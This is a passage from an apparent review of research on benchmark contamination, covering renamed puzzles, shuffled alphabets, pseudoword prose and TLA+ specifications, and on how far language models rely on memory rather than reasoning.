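| Warlpiri | 39.9% | 44.6% | 46.7% | 27.7% |
| Umbrian | 18.7% | 11.5% | 30.0% | 18.7% |
| Kabyle | 27.7% | 12.0% | 24.0% | 19.6% |
| Tariana | 7.1% | 0.0% | 14.1% | 4.1% |
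| Ligurian | 22.9% | 24.8% | 44.8% | 16.9% |
| Amele | 15.0% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| All six | 21.7% | 16.0% | 27.8% | 15.0% |

The models' average fell by 12.8 points, more than twice as much as the people's. The models lost most on Ligurian and Warlpiri, where people lost nothing. Ligurian is closely related to Italian, so a model that knows Italian has an advantage that a monolingual English speaker lacks. Prior knowledge explains the models' loss here better than difficult spelling does.

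The main text gives different figures for what it describes as the same puzzles. There, the models fall from 0.45 to 0.37, a drop of 8.6 points, and reasoning models drop 5.8 points, the same as the best estimate for people. Khouja and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and the conclusion depends on which figures are correct. A 12.8-point drop is just outside the 95 percent interval for people, while an 8.6-point drop is well inside it. The trial therefore gives some evidence that models in general lost more than people did, but no evidence that reasoning models did.

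It is also unclear why people did worse. Those with respelled puzzles tended to give up sooner, though this difference too could be chance (p = 0.071). The researchers suggest that odd-looking words made the puzzles seem harder and discouraged people from trying. Models seem to do more work on disguised text. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares people and models on programs disguised to different degrees, and the models generally wrote longer reasoning as the disguise got heavier.

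The two medallists who checked the puzzles knew the original spellings and found the new ones "disorienting", even though they agreed that the solution hadn't changed. Their position is closer to a model's than that of the 172 participants, because the medallists had learned the old forms and then had to ignore them. Familiarity with the original can evidently make a renamed problem harder for someone who can solve it by reasoning.

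### Newer models on an unpublished Olympiad

The models in LingOly-TOO date from 2025 or earlier, and today's best models do much better on puzzles of this kind. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad while the problems were still secret. Members of the official jury graded the answers and explanations without knowing which model had written them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the 70 needed for a gold medal, and would have placed fourth among the 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

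These scores can't come from memorized problems, but knowledge of the languages could have helped. When models had to pick the real word in a contest language from four options, they were right 37.5 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Sánchez and colleagues then removed the languages' names and background information from the prompts. Opus's automatic score fell from 60.1 to 57.2, and the 95 percent interval for the change ran from a loss of 15.2 points to a gain of 10. Chance could explain the changes for all seven models they tested this way.

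Averaged over the models, scores fell clearly on only one problem, by 5.8 points. It was about Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, and one of its questions depends on knowing that *dnye* means "language", which can be inferred from the language's name. The information about the languages therefore mattered little, but the researchers didn't change the spelling, so the experiment doesn't show how much these models' scores would fall on respelled text.

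Sánchez and colleagues also used the jury's marks to compare models with people. For each item in the marking schemes, they calculated the share of contestants and the share of models that earned the mark. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.57, so models and contestants tended to find the same steps difficult, even though the contestants had no training data to rely on.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

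Both people and models seem to have lost points in the Olympiad trial. Researchers have also argued about a case in which only the models did. The debate began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave four kinds of analogy problem to GPT-3 and to college students. GPT-3 matched or beat the students on most of them without any training on the task, and the researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

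One kind of problem uses strings of letters. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what does "i j k l" change to? The last letter moves one step along the alphabet, so the answer is "i j k m". But GPT-3's training data contained the alphabet in order many times, so the model may have continued a familiar sequence without working out a rule.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore made two changes. In some problems a letter moved two steps instead of one, so that "a b c d" became "a b c f". In others the alphabet was in a new order. GPT-3 failed even on simple variants that people solved. Hodel and West used the human scores to confirm that the new problems made sense, not as a standard for the model to meet, since a model's failure on a problem that nobody can solve is little evidence about its reasoning.

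A shuffled alphabet might begin "g u c p a t m x e k". If "g u c p" changes to "g u c a", then "t m x e" changes to "t m x k". The prompt includes the whole shuffled alphabet, so the solver doesn't need to remember its order but has to use it instead of the usual one.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison with shuffled alphabets and invented ones made of other symbols. For the simplest problems, they collected 1,876 answers from people and 2,140 from GPT models. People's accuracy stayed high with the new alphabets, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. With this many answers, the 95 percent interval around the human average is at most about 2.3 percentage points either way, or somewhat wider if the same person answered several problems, so the human result is much more precise than the one from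 the Olympiad trial.

The contrast was weaker on harder problems, which combine the basic rule with other changes. In one, the answer doubles every letter, so that "i i j j k k l l" becomes "i i j j k k m m". When a problem combined two or three such changes, people and models both did poorly, even with the ordinary alphabet. People gave only 504 answers to these problems, which did not include the invented symbols.

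### What the reply about counting rescues

Webb, Holyoak and Lu answered critics of their original study in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argue that the shuffled alphabet tests an extra skill, because finding the letter one or two steps along requires keeping track of positions in a list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run code to count, it solved the shuffled problems about as well as people. Without code, it did as badly as the critics had found.

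The reply shows that a model can fail on a new alphabet even when it can find the rule. To write a useful program, GPT-4 had to identify that the last letter moves along the given alphabet. A low score on the shuffled version therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the idea of a successor or can only repeat familiar sequences.

The original claim gets less support because it was about GPT-3, and the reply tested GPT-4. People also solved the problems without writing code, so a model that needs code has a weakness they don't share. The code may do more than count, since a program can convert each letter to its position, which turns the problem into one about ordinary numbers and removes the interference from the usual alphabet. Ignoring that alphabet is much of what the test was meant to measure. A stricter test would give the model the position of every letter but leave the rest of the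 problem to it.

Difficulty with counting is also a poor explanation for some of the failures. When the rule moves a letter one step, the solver can find that letter in the printed list and read the one next to it. Lewis and Mitchell included comprehension checks that test this, for example by asking which letter comes after a given one. If a model passes the check but still fails the analogy, something else must be causing the failure. Difficulty with counting is a more convincing explanation when the letter moves two steps.

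### Logic that depends on what people believe

People can also get a problem right or wrong depending on its words, even when its form stays the same. Many people accept the argument "All vegetables are plants, and all carrots are plants, so all carrots are vegetables" because they believe its conclusion. The mistake is obvious when "oaks" replaces "carrots", because the argument then concludes that all oaks are vegetables.

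In Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. To test it, a solver must turn over A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people leave out the 7, and many turn over the 4, which can't break the rule. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, people readily see the need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same.

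Psychologists call these differences content effects. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues looked for them in large language models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). They used the selection task, arguments like the one about carrots, and questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On all three, people and models answered more accurately when the content supported the correct inference. This similarity doesn't prove that people and models reason the same way, because models learn from text written by people and could have picked up the pattern from it.

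Content effects make the drop in scores after renaming harder to interpret. Replacing drinking ages with vosks and trelbs removes helpful knowledge, which should lower the score even of a person who has never seen the problem. Empty symbols can also raise a score when the original words supported the wrong answer, as in the carrot example.

Khouja and colleagues conclude from the drop in performance on respelled puzzles that models often rely on shortcuts instead of genuine reasoning. That conclusion assumes that new names should make no difference to a solver that reasons. People generally don't meet this standard, and applying it to them would imply that most people who pass a logic course don't reason either.

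An answer that changes with the names is still a fault in a model that has to check software or plan deliveries, even if people make the same mistake. A better test of the claim that a model only retrieves what it has memorized is whether renaming lowers its scores more than those of people who can solve the original problems. Lewis and Mitchell's participants could solve the original versions of the simple letter-string problems, but half of the participants in the Olympiad trial could not solve the original problems they were given.

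## How much meaning survives when the words are replaced

Comparisons with people give an idea of how much harder new names make a problem. They don't show how much of the old meaning the new names have removed. In ordinary prose a good deal of it survives, because the rest of the text limits what each missing word could have been. In this short passage, pseudowords replace the nouns and verbs:

"In 1912 a brask vorded from Plimmer with 2,224 snerps. The brask quelmed an dront, and about 1,500 of the snerps skolded."

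Word order shows that the brask did something to the dront and not the other way round. The endings show that the events are in the past and that snerps are countable. Function words, the small grammatical words such as "from" and "of", suggest that Plimmer is where the brask started and that the 1,500 belong to the larger group. The word "an" shows that the original noun must have begun with a vowel sound. Because "brask" and "snerps" occur twice, a reader knows that both sentences are about the same things.

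These clues suggest a journey that went wrong. A reader who remembers that about 1,500 of some 2,224 people died when the *Titanic* sank can infer much more from the numerals. The original passage was "In 1912 a ship sailed from England with 2,224 travellers. The ship rammed an iceberg, and about 1,500 of the travellers drowned." The reader could not work out "iceberg" from the grammar alone and would have to remember it.

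Even young children use such clues. In 1957 Roger Brown showed three- to five-year-olds a picture of hands kneading confetti in a bowl. The children took "sibbing" to mean the action, "any sib" the material and "a sib" an object. Language models use these clues too. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) reports that deleting function words hurts models more than masking them, so the positions of these words are informative even when the words are hidden. In *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction* (2026), a model that filled in hidden words in simple stories had a prediction error 13 percent lower, on average, than word frequencies alone would give. When the researchers shuffled the words in a test of one setting, its error was 0.004 percent lower.

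### Turning disguised passages back into English

Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" is full of invented words. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) measured how much of a text a model can recover after its content words are replaced. They took 50 passages each from podcasts, screenplays and fiction, averaging 557 tokens. A program replaced the stem of each content word with a random pseudoword but kept the original ending, using the same pseudoword for a stem throughout a passage. GPT-5.1, set to medium reasoning effort, then had to translate the passage into ordinary English. They instructed it to ignore any resemblance to real words and to choose specific words instead of "something" or "someone".

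To score a translation, the researchers used an OpenAI model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The score is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the translation and the original, which is 1 for identical texts. Scores for the 150 passages averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.99. As a baseline, the researchers compared each translation with a randomly chosen original from the same genre, which gave 0.43. A bland story that could match any piece of fiction would score about the same in both comparisons, so the 0.16 difference better measures what the translating model recovered about each particular passage.

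Mid-range scores are hard to interpret because, as Lupyan and Yang acknowledge, a translation with the right gist and few correct details can score about the same as one with the wrong gist and some correct details. One of their examples is a sentence about an old mare grazing in a sunny pasture. Without further context, the model wrote about a woman pacing in a small room, which scored 0.37. With more of the passage, it wrote about a young person playing near a path, which scored 0.64. That is above the study's average of 0.59, although the translation contains no horse, pasture or grass. The average therefore doesn't mean that the model recovered 59 percent of the meaning.

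The researchers also degraded the same passages in five other ways:

| Version | What changes | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pseudowords replace content words | 0.59 |
| No auxiliary verbs | Pseudowords also replace words such as "can" and "is" | Lower |
| No auxiliary verbs or prepositions | Pseudowords also replace words such as "from" | Lower |
| Lower case, no numerals | Capitals and numerals disappear | Lower |
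| No punctuation | Only full stops remain | Lower |
| BLANK | The word BLANK replaces every content stem | No measurable difference |

The last result surprised the researchers because BLANK hides which words are the same, and in the standard version, words that occurred several times were easier to translate. Scores varied more with BLANK, as some texts became unrecoverable and others were translated much better. Possibly, the strange words distract the model about as much as their repetition helps it.

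A legal passage shows how much the remaining words and grammar can reveal. Gemini 3 Pro recovered a rule about state law conflicting with federal law from "If a BLANK BLANK BLANKs with BLANK BLANK". It also correctly named Massachusetts as the state in the example, but wrote about cigarette packages where the original had hearing aids. Nothing in the grammar points to Massachusetts, so the model may have drawn on a well-known 2001 Supreme Court case about that state's tobacco advertising rules.

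Only reasoning models did the task well. Base models, trained only to predict text, couldn't do it at all, and instruction-tuned models without reasoning did it badly. Lupyan and Yang report this in a footnote without scores, and rank Gemini 3 Pro first and GPT-5.1 second. Written reasoning probably helps because the model can guess a topic, check the guess against later sentences and revise it.

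### Remembered texts and reconstructed ones

The highest score, 0.99, was for an excerpt from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. From "My skelt's swoaf frurg being Strizz", the model produced "My father's family name being Pirrip". Nothing in the grammar favours Pirrip over any other surname, so the model must have remembered the book. It recovered the excerpt equally well in the BLANK version, but not in the other four. The model apparently recognized the novel from its sequence of function words and punctuation, much as Gemini recognized Sokoban in renamed planning tasks. The words it supplied came from memory, though Lupyan and Yang rightly point out that this is more than parroting, since the prompt contained almost none of Dickens's phrases for the model to continue.

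To test whether having seen a text helps in general, the researchers compared nine pairs of passages on the same topics. One passage in each pair came from a source known to be in OpenAI's training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The seen passages averaged 0.69 and the unseen ones 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published results, t = 0.11 and p = 0.75, are inconsistent, since a t of 0.11 with nine pairs would give a p-value of about 0.9, but neither p-value is close to significant.

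A sample this small can't show that memory makes no difference. Suppose the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.25, which is plausible given that one essay scored 0.92 and the Wikipedia excerpt on its topic scored 0.54. The standard error is then 0.25/√9, or about 0.083, and the 95 percent interval for the advantage of seen texts runs from −0.11 to 0.27. For the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the true advantage, that advantage would have to be about 0.27, which is larger than the 0.16 by which the average translation beat the baseline.

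The pairs do support the narrower claim that a model can recover a passage it has never seen, since one success is enough to show this and the essay that scored 0.92 is one. But even there, the model drew on what it knew about the subject. One sentence introduces "Wourge Phrear-gwurr, who sproles into an ghitch flount with his crurp", and the model wrote "Chow, who moves into an apartment building with his wife". The man is Chow Mo-wan, the main character of Wong Kar-wai's film *In the Mood for Love*. Like Pirrip, the name Chow can't be inferred from grammar, so the model had evidently recognized the plot, which many published texts describe. Both passages in a pair shared a topic, so the comparison tests memory of the wording, not knowledge of the subject.

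*The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives a cleaner case of reconstruction. The researchers substituted nonsense words into a Reddit post published on the day of the experiment, which asked whether people in the Netherlands eat *ontbijtspek*, a kind of bacon, raw. The model turned it into a question about whether the flavour enhancer MSG is safe to eat in the United States. It got the food and the country wrong, but it kept the apology for asking a basic question, the shopping trip with a partner, tasting the food at home before reading the label, and the search through conflicting articles. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", the model changed the food to smoked beef. It also changed its reading of "in both Frare and Nebb" from Google and Wikipedia to "in both English and Dutch".

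### Whether the strings themselves are empty

In these experiments, most of the meaning came from the text around the pseudowords, since replacing them all with BLANK did no harm on average. But the letters of a pseudoword can also suggest some meaning to people. *Pseudowords as probes* compares five models with Italian speakers in two experiments, each with 60 people and 50 items. In the first, participants saw a real word such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism) and chose which of two pseudowords, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. The program fastText represents a string by adding up vectors for the groups of letters in it, and fastText's choices matched 66 percent of the participants' choices. Because participants often disagreed with one another, no fixed set of answers could have matched more than about 71 percent.

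The language models matched only 49 to 59 percent of the choices. Minerva, a small model trained mainly on Italian and English, was the only one to beat chance, and only with one of two prompts. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o chose the same pseudoword in all three runs on 32 percent of the items, while random answers would do so on 25 percent. In the second experiment, the models chose between two real words for one pseudoword. Four of the five beat chance with at least one prompt, but agreement never exceeded 60 percent.

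Pseudowords therefore seem emptier to these models than to people, although the evidence covers one language and models from 2025 or earlier. But a model might also associate a string with something that no person would. David Haslett found in 2025 that models overrate the similarity of words that share a token, even when the shared piece means nothing, as with the Chinese characters for "camel" and "tailbone". Experimenters can limit such effects by reassigning the strings at random in each problem, as Pan and colleagues did with their digit labels.

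Strings can also influence the output slightly just by being in the prompt. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When they asked for a story in a language built from these pairs, the pairs typically made up 57 percent of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's stories. When they kept the list in the prompt but asked for ordinary English, the figure was 0.2 percent, compared with zero without the list. For a Qwen model with reasoning switched on, it was 2.1 percent.

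Models have more trouble with symbols that already have a use. Zimmerman and colleagues described two translation tasks between invented languages, one written in letters and the other mostly in digits and punctuation marks. All five models tested scored higher than random strings on the first. On the second, the reasoning model's typical similarity to the correct answer was 0.65, GPT-4o's was 0.06, and two other models scored zero. The second task also had about 17 rules instead of 15, so the symbols may not account for the whole drop.

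### The argument over understanding

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is a key ingredient of "real" intelligence, not an alternative to it. A database can't look up "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", because nobody had written that sentence before. Given the surrounding text, which was just as disguised, a model turned it into "He dragged a spare chair". The unpublished original was "He dragged a second chair". They see this as a more powerful version of the process people use to read a blurred word in context.

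People can infer some of the meaning from context. In an earlier experiment by De Luca and Lupyan, adults read a disguised children's story of about 600 words once and then answered multiple-choice questions. The word "stronk" stood for "cricket", and 38 percent of readers correctly chose "an insect", compared with none of those who hadn't read the story.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, offer further evidence that people reason this way. They asked 142 people and 46 models about everyday events. Both groups answered correctly that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on, but often failed to answer that soup on a table gets colder. In the models, activity tied to the specific content of a problem did more to produce human-like answers than activity tied to its abstract structure. The best models, DeepSeek-R1 (90 percent) and GPT-5.2 (87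 percent), outscored people, who averaged 71 percent, and matched the pattern of human answers less closely. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, describes a brain-imaging study suggesting that models and people organize meaning differently when it depends on word order, as in "the dog bit the man".

Eryk Salvaggio replied to Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas in Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*. He finds the results remarkable but sees no need to explain them by saying the model thinks. He argues that a person wrote the original passage, the prompt preserves its structure, and the model fills the gaps with probable words. He cites Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning from it. Recovering disguised prose doesn't refute this, because the clues are all formal and the output is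 more text. But if every success counts as a better grasp of form, no experiment of this kind could count against the view.

A more specific, testable claim is that models learn only which words tend to occur near which others. The disguised passages are evidence against it, since they contain few of the original neighbouring words. Zimmerman and colleagues' translation tasks also test it. In one task, the ending *-qw* marks the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so copying it gives the wrong tense. The prompt explained the rules but gave no example translations, and the Qwen model with reasoning sometimes produced the exact answer. The researchers present this as proof that models can form some abstractions, not that they understand language as people do.

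### Choosing material that gives less away

Some experimenters treat sentences made of pseudowords as having structure but no meaning. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) labels them "No" for meaning and "Yes" for structure. This is a fair approximation for single sentences, which usually fit many different situations. It becomes less accurate as a passage gets longer, because each new sentence rules out some interpretations. When Lupyan and Yang revealed passages one sentence at a time, the translations improved as the context grew.

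Natural prose keeps the most clues to its original meaning when words are replaced. A renamed planning puzzle has fewer clues, but its rules may still match a puzzle the model knows. Randomly generated structures, such as Todd and colleagues' algebra sequences, leave little to recognize beyond the type of task.

Generated problems are also less like the work people want models to do. An experimenter who needs natural prose can write about invented events and leave out numerals and names that hint at the content. Before using the passage in a test, the experimenter can ask a strong reasoning model to recover the original text from the version with replaced words. This check is most important when the models being tested can reason at length, because they are the best at recovering the original.

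## Experiments in which the training exposure is known

Even with well-chosen material, a tester who renames the problems usually can't find out whether a model saw the originals in training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their training data. For one of their models, the tester has a single number, which may have three sources:

renaming drop = lost help from memory + effect of the grading + cost of new names.

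A ten-point drop could be split among the three in any proportion. Trials with people give only a rough estimate of the third.

A researcher who trains the model can control what it has seen. The researcher can train two copies of the model on opposite halves of a test, so that each task is familiar to one copy and new to the other, and then compare the copies on the same task. Training only one copy isn't enough, because its half may happen to contain the easier tasks. Bisharat and colleagues used the two-copy design in *ALIAS*, after first measuring how much of the drop in two commercial models' scores came from the grading.

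### Specifications that a program can check

Engineers write specifications of systems in the language TLA+ so that a program called a model checker can search the systems' possible behaviours for design errors. In TLA+-Bench, a language model reads an English description of a system and has to write the matching TLA+ specification. The original human-written specifications come from public GitHub repositories, so a model may have trained on them.

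Bisharat and colleagues took 146 of these originals and replaced the names their writers had given to variables, constants, operators and modules with random strings of the same length. The 111 renamed copies that still passed the parser and the model checker became the test set.

The English descriptions needed more care, because authors often use ordinary words as names. Replacing every occurrence of those names would have turned "as described by Dobre and Suri" into "as described Yf Dobre and Suri". The researchers therefore left most ordinary words alone. A barrier is still called a barrier, for example, so the change is milder than the one in Mystery Blocksworld.

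### The drop that came from grading

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 each wrote five specifications for every version of every task. Under the benchmark's own grading, Opus fell from 28.3 to 18.2 percent correct and GPT-5 from 9.2 to 7.0 percent. The 95 percent interval for Opus's drop is 5.0 to 15.7 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. In a standard contamination test, it would count as evidence of memorization.

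The Barrier task suggests a different cause, which is that renaming changes names the model has to guess. The task describes processes that wait for one another. Each starts in state "b0" and may move to "b1", and once all of them are in "b1", they return to "b0" together. The benchmark grades an answer by running a model checker with a file that names the properties to check. For this task they are TypeOK and BarrierProperty, and the description mentions neither. A model can guess TypeOK, which is customary in TLA+, and might guess BarrierProperty. In the renamed version the file lists Octvcq and Bvwcdylhaazalut, which nobody could guess. All five of Opus's answers to the renamed task failed, although they described the barrier correctly.

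Of the 111 tasks, 78 have at least one hidden name of this kind, and Opus's score on those fell from 11.3 percent to zero. On the other 33 tasks, which state every required name, its score fell from 68.5 to 61.2 percent. The interval for that change runs from a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 18.2 points.

Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same answers by behaviour. Their grader matches the variables and constants in an answer to those in the original, whatever their names. It then checks that the original allows everything the answer does, and that the answer allows everything the original does. Without the reverse check, a system that never moved could pass. The grader accepted all 90 renamed originals that it could handle and rejected all 105 specifications that the researchers had altered to behave differently. On those 90 tasks, the results were:

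| Model and grading | Original | Renamed | Drop in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, by name | 31.8% | 21.3% | 10.4 | 4.7 to 16.9 |
| Opus 4.8, by behaviour | 38.4% | 35.3% | 3.1 | −0.9 to 7.3 |
| GPT-5, by behaviour | 10.9% | 10.9% | 0.0 | −3.6 to 3.3 |

About seven points of Opus's ten-point drop therefore came from the grading. The other three could come from reliance on memory, the difficulty of handling new names, or chance. GPT-5's drop of zero is limited evidence because it solves only 11 percent of the tasks, so its score had little room to fall.

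The behaviour grader also wrongly rejects some answers, such as those that use TRUE and FALSE where the original has 1 and 0. Grading by name can accept wrong answers, because an answer can pass the TypeOK check by defining TypeOK as simply "TRUE". If every answer that passed only the name-based grading counts as correct, Opus's drop is 5.1 points, still half of what the benchmark's grading gives.

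Bisharat and colleagues also tested for memorization directly by showing Opus the first 40 percent of each published file and asking it to continue. For 46 of 111 files, the continuation matched the real file for a run of at least 50 tokens. But this also happened for 25 of the renamed copies, which exist nowhere online, because TLA+ files share many standard phrases. Tasks with a long matching run lost 8.7 points after renaming and the others lost 11.1, so there is no sign of a larger drop for the files Opus continued best.

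### Two copies trained on opposite halves

To separate the effect of memory from the difficulty that new names add, the researchers randomly divided the 111 tasks into groups of 55 and 56. They further trained (fine-tuned) one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model, on each group. They also trained both copies on the same 292 other tasks. Every description in a copy's training set appeared three times, paired with the correct specification.

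For a task *s*, let c be the share of correct answers to the original version and r the share for the renamed one. The measure of memory is the difference in differences, averaged over n tasks:

DiD = (1/n) Σ [(c − r) for the copy that saw s − (c − r) for the copy that did not].

Each bracketed (c − r) is a renaming drop. If the new names alone hurt both copies equally, that effect cancels out, leaving the extra drop on tasks the model has seen. Rearranging the terms shows that this number also equals the benefit of training on a task under its original names minus the benefit under new names.

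Training on a task raised Qwen's behaviour-graded score by 7.6 points when the names were the original ones and by 4.2 points when they were new, a difference of 3.3 points before rounding. On unseen tasks, renaming lowered the score by 4.9 points. Renaming therefore lowered the score on seen tasks by about 3.3 + 4.9 = 8.2 points, and attributing all of that drop to memory would have overestimated memory's part by a factor of 2.5.

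The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 4 31B:

| | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 22.0% | 14.0% | 8.0 |
| New names | 17.1% | 12.7% | 4.4 |
| Renaming drop | 4.9 | 1.3 | 3.6 |

Training clearly helps both models, but it is not clear that renaming removes any of that benefit. The 95 percent interval for the part removed runs from −0.2 to 7.3 points for Qwen and from −0.9 to 8.2 for Gemma. The two estimates are close, but they come from the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker support than two separate experiments would give. The interval for the drop in score caused by new names excludes zero for Qwen (2.0 to 8.4) but not for Gemma (−2.0 to 4.9).

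The formula also assumes that new names lower the score by the same number of points whatever the starting score. Gemma lost about 9 percent of its correct answers on unseen tasks. If it lost the same percentage on seen tasks, new names would lower its score there by 2.0 points, and the part of the drop attributed to memory would shrink from 3.6 points to 2.9.

The probabilities that the models assign to the reference specifications provide much stronger evidence for memory. Training on a task raised Qwen's average log probability per token by 0.34, which makes each token about 40 percent more likely. For the renamed specification, the gain was 0.18, or about 20 percent. The difference of 0.16 has an interval of 0.13 to 0.19 and was positive for all 110 tasks tested. Gemma's difference was 0.15.

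Renaming therefore removed about half of this trace of memory. Some of the loss was on keywords and other text that renaming had not changed, where Qwen's gain fell from 0.31 to 0.24. Familiar names seem to help a model recall the text around them, though most of its memory of that text remains without them.

### How light fine-tuning differs from pretraining

"Unseen" here means unseen in fine-tuning. The original files were public, so Qwen may have been trained on them in pretraining, its original training. Both copies had the same pretraining, so its effect should largely cancel out of the difference in differences, but not out of the 4.9 points on unseen tasks. Bisharat and colleagues write that memory plays no part in this figure, which is true only if pretraining left no useful memory of the files. Both copies had also been trained on 292 specifications with ordinary names, which may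 have made random names harder to use.

The extra length of random names is a less likely explanation. Qwen's answers had a limit of 1,024 tokens, but on the 43 tasks where no answer reached that limit, new names still lowered the score by 9.8 points.

Another pair of Qwen copies trained on the test specifications as bare files, without the descriptions, which is closer to how public code enters training data. Seeing a task in training raised their scores by 2.7 points, with an interval that includes zero. New names lowered their scores on unseen tasks by only 0.4 points, compared with 4.9 before, with the same model and test tasks. Each copy trained only once, and the intervals reflect variation among tasks but not among training runs, so the drop from new names may be less stable than its interval implies.

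Bisharat and colleagues also used a light training method, LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of adjustments to them. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* that models memorize new facts substantially faster when training changes all their weights. Pretraining does change all the weights, so it may leave stronger memories than Bisharat and colleagues' training did.

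Researchers have also controlled exposure during pretraining. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies and jumped at about 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy was at most 0.04 percent, even with 316 copies. Memory accounts for essentially the whole drop, because the models had almost no mathematical ability that these changes could impair. The models had at most 344 million weights, so the result doesn't carry over directly to models that can solve such problems.

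*Hubble* (2025) describes matched pairs of larger models, with test items added to the training text of only one model in each pair. A single copy of an item raised accuracy on three benchmarks, but accuracy on the items left out rose little or not at all, unlike in the fine-tuning experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues. Memorization could also depend on the format. For one benchmark, the added items were multiple-choice questions, and when the model was tested with fill-in-the-blank questions instead, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

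Matched pairs also show that light exposure is hard to detect from outside. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tested several detectors on the *Hubble* models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.56 for items inserted once, and at least 0.96 for items inserted 64 or 256 times. They propose that developers insert a few test items at known rates, since about ten were enough to calibrate the simplest detectors.

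A clean model can also show how much harder an altered test is. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) fine-tuned vision-language models on photographs and tested them on photographs of the same scenes under altered conditions. Accuracy fell by up to 46 percent in the contaminated models and stayed comparatively stable in clean ones.

### Consistent renaming and scrambling

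A decompiler turns a compiled program back into readable code, but it can't recover the programmer's names, so it uses labels such as "param_1". Language models are good at replacing these labels with descriptive names. They may infer the names from the code, or supply names that usually go with code of that kind. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities by damaging the code and measuring how good the models' names were afterward.

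The study used 25 textbook functions and 20 new ones that no model could have memorized, because Asjad wrote them after fixing the analysis plan and kept them unpublished. A separate program scored how similar in meaning the recovered names were to the originals. To estimate the chance level, Asjad compared each function's recovered names with the original names from other functions.

| Functions | Model | Similarity | Chance level |
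|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.367 | 0.257 |
| Textbook | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.392 | 0.255 |
| New | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.309 | 0.237 |
| New | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.328 | 0.223 |

Acceptable synonyms, such as "counter" for "count", score only about 0.43, so the models did fairly well even on the new functions.

Asjad then changed the decompiler's labels in two ways. A simplified loop that reads a string to its end shows the difference:

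| Version | Code |
|---|---|
| Decompiler's labels | for (b = 0; a[b] != 0; b = b + 1) |
| Consistent renaming | for (a = 0; c[a] != 0; a = a + 1) |
| Scrambling | for (b = 0; b[b] != 0; c = a + 1) |

After consistent renaming, the counter is still a single variable. Scrambling draws a new label for each occurrence, so the code no longer shows which value increases or when the loop stops. Asjad counted how many pairs of occurrences that shared a label before the change still shared one afterward. All of them did after consistent renaming, and 28 percent did after scrambling, about as many as would by chance.

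An ideal solver should do equally well after consistent renaming but worse after scrambling, which removes information about the program. If the score doesn't fall after scrambling, the model was probably not using that information. Asjad initially confused the two changes, and a full draft of the study included conclusions about the links between variables based on an experiment that had preserved every link.

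In the final results, neither consistent renaming nor scrambling had a detectable effect for either model. With only 12 of the textbook functions, consistent renaming had seemed to lower Sonnet's score by 0.054 and scrambling by only 0.003, although scrambling removes more. With all 25 functions, both effects were within 0.01 of zero. It is not surprising that consistent renaming did no harm, since "param_1" carries little information to begin with, whereas the names in TLA+ specifications often describe what they stand for.

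The scrambling result is weaker evidence than the name "memorization floor" implies. Asjad warns that the study could miss effects smaller than 0.056, and Sonnet's whole advantage over chance on the new functions was 0.072. Scrambling also leaves the operations in place, so a model can call something "count" because it starts at zero and grows by one, without identifying which variable it is. The performance that remains after scrambling may therefore come from these operations and from general habits of naming, and for the new functions it can't come from memory of the item.

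### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

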